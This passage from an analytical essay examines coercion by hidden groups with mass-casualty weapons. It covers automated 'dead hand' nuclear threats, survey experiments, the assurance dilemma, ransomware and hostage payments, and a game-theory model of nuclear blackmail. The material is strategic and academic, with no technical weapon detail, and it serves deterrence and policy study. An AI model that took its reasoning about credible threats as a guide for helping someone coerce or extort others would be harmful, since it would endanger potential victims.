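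Conceding is worth less if the device might fail to fire after a refusal or might fire after compliance. In the running example, its value is 250 times one minus the sum of those two probabilities. If a clear demand has a 5 percent chance of each error, conceding is worth 225. If a vague demand has a 40 percent chance of the first error and a 45 percent chance of the second, conceding is worth only 37.5, and the target should refuse.

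An automatic threat can also work despite frequent errors. With these numbers, a target that would lose 50 by conceding still does better to concede as long as the two chances add up to less than 80 percent. A simple demand, such as releasing a named prisoner, might therefore work fairly well even though it is compellent, if the target believed in the machine. Better AI might also make vaguer demands easier to automate, but the target would have to trust the AI to judge correctly whether the demand had been met.

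A deterrent demand has no end, so the chance of an accidental firing grows for as long as the device stays on. If the device has a 5 percent chance each month of firing by mistake, the chance of at least one mistake is about 46 percent over a year and 84 percent over three years. Conceding would be worth about 135 over one year but only about 39 over three, if nothing else changed. Automatic deterrence therefore needs an extremely low rate of mistakes. Podvig reports that Soviet designers wanted an unauthorised launch to be about as unlikely as a catastrophic collision with a large asteroid.

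The group could promise to switch the device off if the target complied. But a group that can do that can also switch it off after a refusal, so the target again has reason to doubt r. Without a switch, the group cannot stop a mistaken launch or accept a compromise. Soviet leaders kept the choice of whether to retaliate. Podvig thinks they might not have retaliated against a single missile, or even a single nuclear explosion, because they might have judged it an accident.

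### What the survey experiments found

No government has openly used an automatic nuclear threat to make another government comply, so there is no record to study. Schwartz and Horowitz (2025), in *Out of the Loop*, instead asked British people to imagine a Russian invasion of Estonia, a NATO member, in 2030. In the first version, Vladimir Putin warns NATO not to fire missiles at Russian forces in Estonia or send strike aircraft against them, but does not explicitly threaten to use nuclear weapons. After answering questions about it, respondents read another version in which he says that Russia will immediately launch at least one nuclear weapon at targets in Britain and other European countries if NATO does either.

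Schwartz and Horowitz ran this experiment with 800 members of the public in September 2023. Half read that Putin would make the final decision, and half that Russian AI systems would launch automatically. Both groups read that British and American intelligence agencies had confirmed the order. Schwartz and Horowitz repeated the experiment with about 1,060 people in February 2024, but removed the statements about who or what would make the final decision because a real system might allow a human to override it. In October 2024 they tested 117 members of the British parliament, who read all three versions, with the two explicit threats in random order.

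An explicit nuclear threat had a clear effect, whether or not it was automatic. In the first experiment, 35 percent of respondents given the vague warning thought Russia would probably use a nuclear weapon if NATO ignored it, compared with 56 percent of those given an explicit threat. Support for ignoring the threat was 54 percent in the first group and 45 percent in the second.

Automation also seemed to influence public opinion. In the first experiment, respondents' average estimate of the chance that Russia would carry out its threat was 12.3 percentage points higher when the threat was automatic than when Putin kept the decision. The share who strongly opposed defying the threat was also higher, at 20 percent compared with 10.9 percent. In the second experiment, automation again made the threat more believable, but its effect on willingness to back down was no longer statistically significant.

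The members of parliament reacted differently. The last column of the table uses a seven-point scale, where higher numbers mean more opposition to defying the threat.

| Threat the MPs read | Chance of nuclear use if NATO defies it | Chance of nuclear use by mistake | Opposition to defying it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vague | 34.3% | Not given | 2.5 |
| Explicit, Putin decides | 38.5% | 26.3% | 2.8 |
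| Explicit, automatic | 39.1% | 28.2% | 3.0 |

Automation barely changed the MPs' estimates of the danger, but they were about 9 percentage points less likely to support defying the automatic threat than the one that left the decision to Putin. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that the MPs may have been less certain of their estimates for an unfamiliar system that nobody could bargain with, or may have thought backing down would be easier to justify to voters.

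The compliance condition raises a further difficulty, because automation may also increase the danger to a target that complies. In the first experiment, automation raised the public's estimate of the chance of a strike after defiance by 12.3 points, but it also raised the estimated chance of a mistaken strike without defiance by more than 13. The first figure is part of p, the chance of harm after a refusal, and the second is part of q, the chance of harm after compliance, so the gap between them did not grow. Among the MPs, the gap was about 12 points when Putin decided and 11 when the machine did. Schwartz and Horowitz argue that fear of accidents may encourage a target to back down. That makes sense if backing down ends the danger, for instance because Russia would then switch the system off. Otherwise, the target would still face the risk of accidents after conceding.

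People do not necessarily weigh risks as the condition prescribes, and the respondents who were more inclined to back down may have been more frightened. Their fear could still give a coercer leverage. But the experiments tested a clear line that Russian radar and satellites could monitor, and respondents knew that the arsenal existed, so the results provide little evidence about a vague demand from an unknown group.

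### The American argument over a dead hand

In *America Needs a "Dead Hand"*, Lowther and McGiffin (2019) argued that the United States might need an automated response system because hypersonic weapons, stealthy cruise missiles and the military use of AI were cutting the time a president would have to detect an attack, choose a response and transmit the order. They were mainly concerned with whether a president could respond in time, whereas a hidden coercer has to convince others that it would want to respond. A machine might address both problems, but lack of time is a stronger reason for a government to build one.

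The proposal drew comparisons with *Dr. Strangelove*, and O'Brien (2019) replied in *Whither Skynet?* that an American dead hand should remain "a dead issue". Schwartz and Horowitz review the wider debate and describe several reasons for worry. An AI system would have almost no data on nuclear war to train on. Operators may trust a computer too readily, and its speed may leave them no time to correct a mistake. A third party might also hack the system and trigger a strike on another country.

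In September 1983, Soviet satellites appeared to detect several missiles launched from the United States. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, judged the alarm false and told his superiors so. Soviet procedure would still have required further decisions before a launch, but a machine that fired on satellite data alone would have had no human to catch the error. Blair and Panofsky (2007) wrote that American and Russian warning crews had to assess possible attacks almost daily and had three minutes to reach a preliminary conclusion. If a computer assessed one such event a day and mistook one in 100,000 for an attack, the chance of a false launch would be about 3.6 percent over ten years. A system that launches only after detecting nuclear explosions avoids most of these mistakes.

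Lowther and McGiffin repeated their case five years later in *America Needs a Dead Hand More than Ever*, citing China's growing arsenal, North Korea's expansion and Russia's threats over Ukraine. The United States, China, Britain and France have moved in the other direction, at least in public. Schwartz and Horowitz note that all four have made policy commitments to limit the use of AI and automation in nuclear command.

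### Medvedev's reminder

In the summer of 2025 Donald Trump gave Russia ten days to end its war in Ukraine. Dmitry Medvedev, a former Russian president who was then deputy chairman of Russia's Security Council, called each new ultimatum "a step toward war", according to RFE/RL. Trump told him to watch his words. On 31 July Medvedev replied that Trump should remember how dangerous the "non-existent in nature 'Dead Hand'" could be, as quoted in TheBlaze's *Unintended consequences*.

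The next day Trump announced that he had ordered two nuclear submarines to "the appropriate regions" in case Medvedev's remarks were more than words (Axios, *Trump orders nuclear submarines closer to Russia "just in case"*, 2025). He did not say whether they carried nuclear weapons or were only nuclear-powered, and the navy declined to comment. The Kremlin then urged everyone to be careful with nuclear rhetoric and said that Putin decides Russian foreign policy (Meduza, *Kremlin spokesman says everyone should be extremely cautious with nuclear rhetoric*, 2025).

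Medvedev's post was hardly a test of automatic coercion, since he did not command the system and made no clear demand. Perimeter was also irrelevant to the dispute because, as far as outsiders know, it would act only after a nuclear attack on Russia, which Trump had not threatened. The United States nevertheless responded with a show of force rather than a concession, and Lavikainen (2025), in *US nuclear signalling towards Russia*, considered the response useful for deterring Russian nuclear coercion.

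### Could a small group prove that its device is automatic?

Respondents in the survey experiments read that intelligence agencies had confirmed the automatic launch system. A target facing an unknown group would usually have only the group's word. If the target believes that the group would strike 2 percent of the time when it keeps control, and always when the device is automatic, it must think there is at least an 18 percent chance that the device is automatic for conceding to be worthwhile in the running example. This assumes that the device never fires after compliance. If an attack would do 1,000,000 units of harm instead of 1,000, conceding would be worth 5,000 even if the group had kept control, so the threat would not need the device.

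The group would gain the most by convincing the target that nobody can stop the weapon while secretly keeping a way to stop it. Its threat would then have the credibility of a dead hand, but the group could still correct a mistake. The target can work this out, so the group's claim that nobody can stop the weapon should do little to change its mind.

Evidence would not help much either. A demonstration might show that a device responds to a signal, but not that its makers have no hidden way to override it. Inspectors would have to examine the whole system to establish that, and letting them do so would probably reveal the weapon. Proof is difficult even for a state. American intelligence tracked Perimeter's 1984 test and former Soviet officials have since described the system, but specialists still disagree about how much of it was automatic. A small group with a deadline would have to settle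 the same question in days.

If the group did succeed, the target would have to consider how often the device might go wrong. The Soviet Union had years, test ranges and a large engineering establishment to reduce the risk of a mistaken launch, and it still kept people in the chain of command. A small group could not test its system nearly as thoroughly without attracting attention. If it set the device to fire when police attacked the group, for example, a broken sensor or an accident that cut off its members could look like an attack. A government that believed such a device existed would be less willing to raid the group's known members, since killing or capturing them might set off the weapon. But it would have even more reason to search for the weapon, whether or not it had met the group's demands.

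## Why a target doubts that compliance will end the threat

Meeting a hidden coercer's demands would not remove the weapon, because a successful threat does not use it up. A group that wins a prisoner's release still has the weapon and has learned that the government will give in. In the compliance condition, q is the chance that the group attacks anyway, and C includes the losses from whatever it demands next.

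### What the first concession buys

In the running example, refusing costs the target 100 on average. Conceding costs 90, made up of 50 for the demand and 40 for the danger that remains. Suppose there is also a chance, d, that each concession leads to another demand of the same size. A target that always gave in would then expect to lose

50 ÷ (1 − d) + 40

If d is one in ten, the total is about 96, and conceding is still slightly better. If d is one in two, the total is 140. Refusing at the start is better whenever d is above one in six.

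The target could instead pay once and refuse the next demand. Suppose the group is certain to return and would not attack before then. The target would lose 50 now to postpone an average loss of 100. The delay is worth something if the search continues. With the earlier 2 percent daily chance of finding the weapon, a five-week pause would cut the later loss to about 49, so the payment would roughly break even. A ten-week pause would leave the target about 26 better off than refusing at once. A group that understood this would return quickly, although it would then find it harder to persuade anyone that the next payment was the last.

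A concession can also make the next demand harder to refuse. *The Art of Coercion* (Pauly 2025) gives the example of Czechoslovakia, which lost its border fortifications when it ceded the Sudetenland to Germany in 1938. Hawaii's sugar industry came to depend on American buyers after a trade agreement in 1876, and Washington used that dependence to demand exclusive rights to Pearl Harbor. A hidden group could spend a ransom on another weapon, or recruit the prisoners whose release it had won.

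Resisting can also undermine a state's deterrent if it uses up the resources the state needs to confront later challengers, as Treisman (2004) shows in a formal model of appeasement. A government that spent a year's police budget searching for one group's weapon might be less able to deal with the next group. This is a reason to concede when several coercers are waiting, provided the concession does not attract more of them.

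### The assurance dilemma

Pauly argues that what a coercer does to make its threat more credible makes its promise of restraint less credible, and calls this the assurance dilemma. A stronger coercer is better able to carry out a threat, but the target is also less able to stop it from attacking after compliance. A coercer that gives up its means of punishment to prove its good intentions no longer has a threat. Many scholars have instead assumed that the promise is credible without further effort, because punishing has downsides for the coercer and a coercer that has got what it wants should have no reason to do it.

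Pauly uses the dilemma to explain why powerful states are bad at coercion. Besides the 36 percent success rate for stronger coercers, he cites three counts of American threats, in which 18, 29 and 31 percent succeeded. He also found that American National Security Strategy documents since 1987 contain, on average, thirteen times as many threats as assurances.

Strong states may also fail because they ask for too much, as Pauly accepts, or because only stubborn targets let a dispute reach the point of a threat. Kydd and McManus conclude from a model in *Threats and Assurances in Crisis Bargaining* that threats are widely useful, whereas assurances are necessary only when war would result without them. But if targets often doubted the promise that compliance would end the threat, we would expect a low success rate, and some targets clearly did not doubt the threat itself. Saddam Hussein believed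 before 2003 that the United States would act against him and resisted anyway, according to an article on War on the Rocks.

One reason Pauly gives for why even a sincere coercer might punish a target that complies is that the coercer has several demands and only one punishment. Schelling noticed that his children defied him when they saw he was "mad already". Pauly's remedy is to attach a separate punishment to each demand, so that meeting one demand removes part of the threat. A group with a single weapon cannot do this. If it wants a prisoner released and troops withdrawn, a government that releases the prisoner still faces the whole threat over the troops.

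A target may also doubt that the coercer controls everyone who can carry out the threat. In 1757 a French general accepted the surrender of Fort William Henry, in North America, and let its British garrison leave. France's Native allies, who had travelled hundreds of miles expecting plunder, did not accept the terms and attacked the retreating columns, causing dozens of casualties. Governments can buy off such spoilers or keep them out of the talks, and can let the target see this. A hidden group may also have factions, but identifying them would help the search, so the target cannot tell whether the negotiator controls the people with the weapon.

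The coercer may also change its mind because of what it learns from a concession. In the talks that preceded the Soviet invasion of Finland in 1939, Soviet negotiators pointed at a map and asked "would you perhaps give up this island?", according to *A Bargaining Theory of Coercion*. The Finns saw what they were doing and refused to answer, since an answer would have shown how far Finland would go. A government that pays a hidden coercer similarly reveals that it takes the weapon seriously.

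American policy towards Japan in 1941 shows how demands can grow in response to concessions. The United States had supplied about 80 percent of Japan's oil imports before cutting them off. *The True Sources of Coercive Leverage* recounts that the Japanese ambassador offered significant concessions on 28 August, and that President Roosevelt replied on 3 September by adding two conditions. On 26 November, when Japan again seemed ready to make a deal, Roosevelt made ten more demands. Japan attacked Pearl Harbor eleven days later. In Pauly's reading, its leaders had concluded that nothing they conceded would end the embargo. This can only be part of the explanation, since Japan also wanted an empire in Asia, and Pauly himself cites its diplomacy that year as an example of a state that kept negotiating after deciding on war.

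Pauly thinks an assurance also explains one of the successes. In October 1962 President Kennedy promised not to invade Cuba if the Soviet Union removed its missiles, and secretly offered to withdraw American missiles from Turkey. Research in Russian archives suggests that Khrushchev was preparing to accept the promise without the missile trade. An invasion would have required ships and troops, so the Soviet Union could have seen one coming. A government that had met a hidden coercer's demands would have no comparable warning that the group was about to break its promise.

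### Libya's bargain

In 2003 Muammar Qaddafi agreed with the United States and Britain to give up Libya's nuclear weapons programme. Pauly argues that the invasion of Iraq that March, which many people credit with frightening him into the agreement, made him readier to explore a deal but also more afraid that his coercers would disarm him and attack anyway. The invasion and the capture of Saddam Hussein that December led him to ask for more assurance rather than give in at once.

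The United States and Britain spent months reassuring Muammar Qaddafi. They kept likely spoilers out of the talks and showed him intelligence from inside A. Q. Khan's smuggling network, which had supplied Libya, so he knew that a confession would reveal little they did not already know. According to Cebul and colleagues, he also repeatedly sought and received assurances that the United States would not pursue regime change. Eight years later, during Libya's civil war, American and British air power helped to overthrow him.

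Pauly had fewer documents for Libya than for his other cases, because nobody knows what became of the government's archives, so he relies more on the recollections of American and British officials. Qaddafi had also given up an unfinished programme, and it is impossible to say whether keeping it would have saved him in 2011. Iran still accepted limits on its nuclear programme in 2015, so Qaddafi's fate did not make every later promise worthless. But it gives anyone asked to surrender a weapon a reason to wonder what will protect them afterwards.

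### Why strength can make a promise harder to believe

The Soviet demands on Finland in 1939 included a naval base, a new border near Leningrad and several islands. Finland refused, although it was far weaker. The Soviet Union attacked, lost perhaps 127,000 soldiers in a little over three months, and took more territory than it had first demanded.

*Goliath's Curse* (Sechser 2010) uses this crisis to explain why weak states defy strong ones. A target that gives in may invite further demands by gaining a reputation for giving in, so it resists to discourage them. A challenger could compensate the target with a side payment or ask for less, but strong challengers tend to underestimate the harm to the target's reputation and offer too little. Cebul and colleagues propose a simpler explanation, that the target keeps what it has because it expects intolerable demands whether or not it concedes.

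*Reputations and Signaling in Coercive Bargaining* (2018), Sechser's later test of a related idea on more than 200 coercive threats, reports that coercers with limited ability to make new challenges succeeded more often. A group with a single weapon can carry out its threat only once, but it can repeat the threat until then. Its ability to make new demands is limited by how long it can keep the weapon hidden and working. A target that expects to find the weapon within a few months has less to fear from later demands, but it also has more reason to stall over the present one.

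Cebul and colleagues ran an experiment to separate the effects of power and reputation. In March 2018 they asked 1,028 Americans to imagine a crisis in 2025 in which China demanded that the United States recognise its claim to the Diaoyu Islands, which Japan administers and calls the Senkaku Islands. Some respondents read that China had military superiority in the region, and others that the United States did. They also read that China had divided another island chain with Vietnam in 2020 and had since either kept to the agreement or pressed for more.

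When China had superiority, respondents rated its threat about 0.4 points more credible on a five-point scale and its promise about 0.2 points less credible. When China had a record of keeping the agreement with Vietnam, they rated its promise about a third of a point more credible and were about 13 percent less willing to resist. The record had no clear effect on the credibility of the threat.

Greater power also reduced resistance, because it strengthened the threat more than it weakened the promise. The typical respondent thought China as likely as not to carry out its threat, so more power could make the threat more convincing. Cebul and colleagues suspect that extra power could backfire once the target already believes the threat. A hidden coercer's target mostly does not believe the threat at first, so evidence of power might help the coercer even while making its promise less credible.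 However, the experiment measured ordinary Americans' views of a state with a known army, and one earlier agreement was enough to give that state a reputation. An unknown group would have no earlier agreement to point to.

Cebul and colleagues summarise the political scientist Max Abrahms's "credibility paradox", in which extreme violence makes terrorists' threats more believable but their promises less so, because people infer extreme aims from extreme methods. They object that the paradox leaves no room for threats and promises to vary independently. It still seems likely to apply to a group that threatens to destroy a city unless one prisoner is freed, since few people would expect one prisoner to satisfy such a group.

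### Paying for stolen data and paying for hostages

Nobody has a record of payments to hidden coercers with mass-casualty weapons, but criminals often extort money from companies and public bodies by attacking their computers. Some lock the victim's files and sell the key. The victim soon learns whether the payment worked, and word spreads when it does not. The NotPetya attack began in Ukraine in June 2017 and reached 64 other countries, but it had no means of unlocking the files it scrambled. *The True Sources of Coercive Leverage* reports that NotPetya and WannaCry together collected barely $100,000. In 2019 the mayor of Baltimore refused to pay a $76,000 ransom, partly because nobody could guarantee that the city would get its files back.

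Other criminals copy the data and threaten to publish it. A victim who pays gets only a promise to delete the copies, and cannot check that the criminals have kept it. In late December 2024 a hacker broke into PowerSchool, which runs the most widely used student records system in American schools. The breach exposed data on more than 60 million students and more than nine million teachers, according to The Record's *Despite ransom payment, PowerSchool hacker now extorting individual school districts*. PowerSchool paid a ransom, and the hacker sent a video that appeared to show the deletion.

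After paying the hacker, PowerSchool told its customers that it believed the data were gone (Dissent, 2025, *PowerSchool paid a hacker's extortion demand*). By early May 2025, someone was demanding money from individual school districts and including data with the demands. Langreo and Prothero (2025), in *PowerSchool Paid a Hacker's Ransom. Now Cyber Criminals Are Threatening Schools*, knew of only a couple of cases at that point. The Government of the Northwest Territories, in Canada, advised anyone who received such a demand not to respond.

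The Record attributed the new demands to the same hacker, while PowerSchool's statement referred only to "a threat actor". The uncertainty matters because a video of one copy being erased does not show how many others exist or who has them. So q includes the chance that somebody else will use a copy, even if the original thief keeps his word. The payment may have delayed the new demands by little more than four months.

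Decoding Cyber's *PowerSchool Paid the Ransom, But It Wasn’t Enough* quotes PowerSchool as acknowledging a risk that the criminals would keep the data despite their assurances, and as saying that paying had still seemed the best option. Mistrust therefore does not always prevent payment. Data thieves have a high p, because the victim usually knows they have the data and they lose almost nothing by publishing it. If p is 90 percent and q is 60 percent, paying makes sense when the harm is more than about three times the ransom. If a hidden coercer has a p of 10 percent and q is lower in the same proportion, the threatened harm must be more than about thirty times the demand. In the running example it is only twenty times the demand, so the target should refuse.

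A survey suggests that paying a ransom often does not end the attacks. Infosecurity Magazine's *PowerSchool Admits Ransom Payment Amid Fresh Extortion Demands* cites a 2024 study by Cybereason, a security company, in which 78 percent of victims who had paid suffered another attack, often by the same criminals. Without a comparable figure for victims who refused to pay, this does not show that paying caused the second attack. Many victims may not have fixed the weakness that let the criminals in.

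Kidnappers can make a more convincing promise because they cannot keep a hostage they have returned. Once the hostage is home, the family can see that the kidnappers have nothing left to threaten, and q is close to zero unless they seize the same person again. This helps explain why many families and some governments pay. European hostages have survived at a much higher rate than American and British ones, which fits the idea that payment usually brings release, although the comparison is between nationalities, not individual payments.

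A hostage's release ends the threat to that person, but kidnappers can still seize another of the government's citizens. Three Americans held in Lebanon were released between September 1985 and November 1986, during the secret arms sales to Iran. Kidnappers there seized three more in the autumn of 1986.

### What could end the threat

If everyone knew that the group had exactly one weapon and could not get another, handing it over would end the threat, much as releasing a hostage would. If its makers could produce more, or nobody knew how many there were, handing one over would be closer to deleting one copy of a stolen file.

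| Remedy | One hostage | One weapon, known to be the only one | Weapons that the group can copy, or an unknown number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surrender | Ends the threat to that person | Ends the threat, but leaves the group unprotected | Removes one weapon |
| Staged exchange | Impossible with one hostage | Impossible with one weapon | Possible, but outsiders cannot tell which stage is the last |
| Guarantor | Can hold the money until the release | Can take the weapon and hold the payment | Can confirm only what it has received |
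| Reputation | Helps kidnappers who have released others | Helps only a group with a record | Helps only a group with a record |

Paying only on delivery of the sole weapon would be a very good bargain for the target. A bluffer would have nothing to deliver and would get nothing. If the weapon is 50 percent likely to be real, the target would pay 50 half the time, an average of 25, whereas refusing costs 100. The target would also face no further danger from the weapon.

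The group, however, would lose its protection by handing over the weapon, so it too would need an assurance that the other side cannot easily give. Suppose it values the prisoner's release at 60 and would lose 200 if the government captured or killed its members. It should hand over the weapon only if doing so raises the chance of capture or death by less than 30 percentage points. A government could promise not to pursue the group, but it would have little reason to keep the promise once it had the weapon, and its voters, courts and successors might insist on arrests.

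If the target does not know how many weapons the group has, handing one over could strengthen the group's next threat, because receiving a real weapon would prove that the group had been able to get one. Suppose the target was 50 percent sure that the first weapon existed and, after meeting the demand and receiving it, thought there was a 60 percent chance of another. Its expected loss from refusing the next demand would be 120, compared with 100 for the first.

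A staged exchange limits what either side can lose at each step. A group with five weapons might hand over one for each prisoner released. But it would want to keep the last weapon as protection, and a government that still faced one mass-casualty weapon would have gained little from getting the other four.

Third parties sometimes make such bargains possible. Pauly cites the political scientist Barbara Walter's argument that they can help to end civil wars by guaranteeing the safety of both sides. He also describes a guarantee that did not hold. In 2023 Iran agreed to release five American detainees in return for access to $6 billion of its own oil revenue, which had been frozen in South Korean banks. The money went to Qatar, which was to oversee its release. After Iran had sent the detainees home, but before it had used any of the money, Hamas, a Palestinian group that Iran supports, attacked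 Israel, and Washington persuaded Qatar to freeze the money again.

A hidden group would have even more trouble finding a reliable guarantor. A government that agreed to hold the group's weapon or shelter its members would face heavy pressure from the target and could expect to be accused of complicity. The government could confirm that it had received a weapon, but only the group would know whether it had more.

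That leaves reputation, which can work even when outsiders cannot count the weapons, because the coercer has something to lose by breaking its word. Ransomware gangs and kidnappers who want future victims to pay have a reason to keep their promises to earlier ones. A hidden group would value such a record only if it expected to threaten someone again. If it planned to threaten other governments, it might well keep its promise to this one, but those governments would then have good reason to join the search.

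## Whether a terrorist group with one weapon would bargain or attack

Threatening one government after another makes sense only for a group that would rather bargain than attack. Ackerman finds that almost all writing on nuclear terrorism deals with whether terrorists could get a nuclear weapon, and takes for granted that they would attack with it. No group has yet faced the choice between bargaining and attacking with such a weapon. The Combating Terrorism Center's *Terrorists and Weapons of Mass Destruction* (2026) says that in the years after September 2001 terrorists only experimented with crude weapons of low lethality. The evidence therefore consists of what groups have said, what they have done with lesser weapons, and models of what they would gain.

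### Reasons to hold the weapon back

McIntosh and Storey (2018), in *Between acquisition and use*, challenge the idea that a terrorist organisation with a nuclear weapon would inevitably try to set it off, which they call the acquisition-use presumption. They argue that the organisation would have more attractive options, that its internal politics would make a decision to detonate unlikely, and that a nuclear attack would increase the threats it faced.

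McIntosh and Storey name four alternatives to an immediate attack: blackmail, opacity, latency and dormancy. Global Security Review's *Deterring Nuclear Terrorism in the Era of Great Power Competition* describes these as a range from open threats to complete secrecy until the weapon explodes. Opacity would mean letting others suspect a weapon without confirming it, and latency would mean stopping short of a finished one. A group that chose dormancy would store its weapon and tell nobody, so it would not be coercing anyone. Even if McIntosh and Storey are right that the group would hold back, it might not bargain.

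Some evidence supports their point about increased threats, since Lieber and Press found that investigators trace terrorist attacks more often as the death toll rises. Global Security Review argues that the certainty of massive retaliation would deter a nuclear attack whichever of the four options a group had chosen. It adds that terrorists depend on the people around them, who might turn on a group that exposed them to retaliation. Retaliation is hardly certain against a group that nobody can find, but losing local support could hurt even a well-hidden group.

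However, fear of retaliation also weakens blackmail, because the more it discourages the group from attacking, the less leverage the group has.

Bell's *Defending the "Acquisition-use presumption" in assessing the likelihood of nuclear terrorism* (2019) finds all three of McIntosh and Storey's arguments unpersuasive and concludes that the presumption is still a valid basis for theorising. The fact that few groups want such a weapon counts in the presumption's favour. Ackerman counts only 18 recorded plots to get one, some of them probably not very serious, and thinks that a group would have to be indifferent to enormous loss of life even to consider using one. Most of the motives he lists are reasons to detonate the weapon, such as a wish to kill huge numbers of people or bring about the end of the world. Only two are reasons to keep it: prestige and the wish to deter or coerce a much stronger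 enemy.

### What violent groups have wanted

The case for restraint predates the debate between Bell and his opponents. In 1975 Jenkins, the RAND researcher who also studied kidnappings, asked whether terrorists would go nuclear and argued that they wanted a large audience more than a large number of deaths. A group with a political cause needs sympathisers, and killing a city's population would repel most of them. It would have little use for a nuclear weapon except as a threat, and its need for sympathisers would make that threat hard to believe.

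Jenkins was writing about the groups of his day. Ian Bellany writes that Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult that sought anthrax and a nuclear weapon, was the first to abandon this restraint, and that the attacks of September 2001 changed attitudes further. In 1995 Aum released nerve gas on the Tokyo subway, killing more than a dozen people, and made no demand. Aum could have bargained with its weapon but attacked instead, though one case cannot settle what other groups would do.

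Al-Qaeda's behavior is harder to predict. Dunn (2005), in *Can al Qaeda Be Deterred from Using Nuclear Weapons?*, examined the assumption that it would quickly use any nuclear weapon it acquired. Documents seized in Afghanistan proved that al-Qaeda had tried to get one but not what it intended to do with it. An attack would fit its preference for spectacular destruction and its habit of finishing what it started. But its planners often spent a year or more on an operation, so they might think carefully about the best use of a weapon they could not replace. Dunn also thought that financiers and suppliers might be easier to deter than the leaders, and that the leaders might worry about alienating the Muslims they hoped to unite in a caliphate.

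Osama bin Laden's statements support both the view that such a group would bargain and the view that it would attack. In 1998 he said it would be a sin for Muslims not to seek weapons "that would prevent the infidels from inflicting harm on Muslims". Two months after the 2001 attacks he told a Pakistani journalist, "We have the weapons as deterrent." Ellingsen (2009) knew of no serious analyst who had believed him. Charles Blair (2009), in *Jihadists and Nuclear Weapons*, thinks jihadists might see a nuclear weapon as an effective tool of blackmail, but he also describes a strong strain of belief in a final purifying destruction. Harmouch (2025), in *Al-Qaeda and WMD Terrorism*, finds that al-Qaeda's writings treat weapons of mass destruction both as weapons to use and as "strategic equalizers" against the West. In June 2025 a senior figure in its Yemeni branch repeated that it was preparing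 attacks on the United States that would surpass those of 2001.

These statements are weak evidence, because talk of deterrence is easy and makes a group sound like a state. They do show that al-Qaeda's leaders had thought about uses other than an immediate attack.

Ackerman expects bargaining mainly from groups that hope to become states, such as insurgents fighting for territory. A less apocalyptic jihadist group might also bargain to get foreign troops out of the Middle East, and a criminal organisation might do so to protect a smuggling route. All of these groups want something that a government can grant, and most hope to survive to benefit from it.

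### Whether violence has won concessions

A group deciding whether to bargain would also want to know whether governments give in to terrorists. The American political scientist Robert Pape argued in 2003 that suicide terrorism spread because it worked. He recorded 188 suicide attacks from 1980 to 2001, most of them part of organised campaigns. Eleven of those campaigns had ended, and in six of the eleven the target government had made significant policy changes toward the attackers' goals.

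Max Abrahms, who proposed the credibility paradox, disagreed in his 2006 article *Why Terrorism Does Not Work*. He examined 28 groups that the American government had listed as foreign terrorist organisations and found that they had achieved only three of their 42 policy objectives. Groups that attacked civilians more often than military targets consistently failed.

Pape's and Abrahms's success rates differ partly because Pape counted movement towards the attackers' goals after a campaign, while Abrahms asked whether groups had achieved their aims. Six of Pape's eleven campaigns were against Israel, so his rate is weak evidence about governments in general. Pape also thought that suicide terrorism could win only modest concessions, because a state will not give up anything central to its wealth or security.

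Later research has not settled the matter. Page Fortna found in a 2015 study of civil wars that rebels who used terrorism fared worse than those who did not, although their wars lasted longer. Jakana Thomas reported in 2014 that African rebels who carried out more terrorist attacks were more likely to get negotiations and received more concessions. Eric Gould and Esteban Klor found in 2010 that attacks in Israel made people living nearby more willing to give up territory, but that the effect reversed beyond a certain level of violence. A mass-casualty attack would presumably be far beyond that level.

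All of these studies measure the effects of violence that groups had already committed. A group with a hidden weapon would demand concessions in exchange for not using it, so hostage-taking is a closer comparison. Hostage-takers have sometimes won concessions, but governments could usually confirm that the hostages existed.

### A game of threats and bluffs

Ellingsen used a signalling game to argue that blackmail is almost never a terrorist's best use of a nuclear weapon. In the game, only the group knows whether it has a weapon, and the government has to infer this from what the group does. A group with a weapon can attack without warning or send a threat, and a group without one can bluff or do nothing. A government that receives a threat can use force to try to stop the attack, concede, or dismiss the threat as a hoax.

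He looks for a solution called a perfect Bayesian equilibrium, which consists of a plan for each kind of group, a plan for the government, and the government's belief about whether the weapon is real. No player can do better by changing plans while the others keep to theirs, and the government's belief has to fit the plans. For example, if only bluffers send threats, a government that receives one must believe it is a bluff.

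The basic game strongly favors force. It assumes that force always stops the attack at no loss to the government, that an attack without warning always succeeds, and that the group gains from an explosion. If the government dismisses a threat, its average loss is e × H, where e is the probability it assigns to the weapon being real and H is the harm from an attack. If it concedes, it loses at least C, the loss from meeting the demand. Force is therefore the best choice unless the government is certain that the threat is a bluff.

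This game has two equilibria. In one, groups with weapons attack without warning, only bluffers send threats, and the government dismisses them. Ellingsen discards this equilibrium as too fragile, because bluffers gain nothing by bluffing and the government must be certain that no group with a weapon would ever send a threat. If groups with weapons gained even a little from embarrassing a government that had dismissed a real threat, some would send threats and the equilibrium would collapse. In the other equilibrium, the government is ready to use force against any threat, so nobody attempts blackmail. Groups with weapons attack without warning, and groups without them do nothing.

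Ellingsen then relaxes his assumptions to see whether this second equilibrium survives. It survives even if force can fail, provided the government thinks the group would prefer the explosion to the concession. Force still reduces the danger, whereas conceding loses the government C and leaves the danger unchanged.

The result can change if the government thinks the group prefers the concession. Using force then leaves an average loss of e × (1 − s) × H, where s is the chance that force stops the attack. The government does better to concede when

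e × (1 − s) × H > C

This compliance condition applies to a group that always strikes after a refusal and never after compliance. In the running example, with a harm of 1,000, a cost of 50 and a 50 percent chance of stopping the attack, the government should concede if it thinks the weapon is more than 10 percent likely to be real. But bluffers also gain when the government concedes, so every group sends a threat. If more than nine groups in ten are bluffing, the government does better to use force, and no blackmail succeeds.

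Ellingsen next allows for the possibility that an attack without warning also fails. A group that expects a threat to be met with force still attacks without warning if a surprise attack is more likely to succeed than one the government expects. Ellingsen thinks this is almost always true, because a warning prompts the defenders to search. Finally, he adds a cost to using force. Dismissing the threat then becomes attractive to the government only when the weapon is very unlikely to be real or that cost is extremely high.

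| Version of the game | Group with a weapon | Group without one | Government's answer to a threat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic game, fragile equilibrium | Attacks without warning | Bluffs | Dismisses it |
| Basic game, main equilibrium | Attacks without warning | Does nothing | Uses force |
| Force can fail, and the government thinks the group prefers the explosion | Attacks without warning | Does nothing | Uses force |
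| Force can fail, the government thinks the group prefers the concession, and e × (1 − s) × H > C | Sends a threat | Bluffs | Concedes |
| The same, but e × (1 − s) × H < C | Attacks without warning | Does nothing | Uses force |

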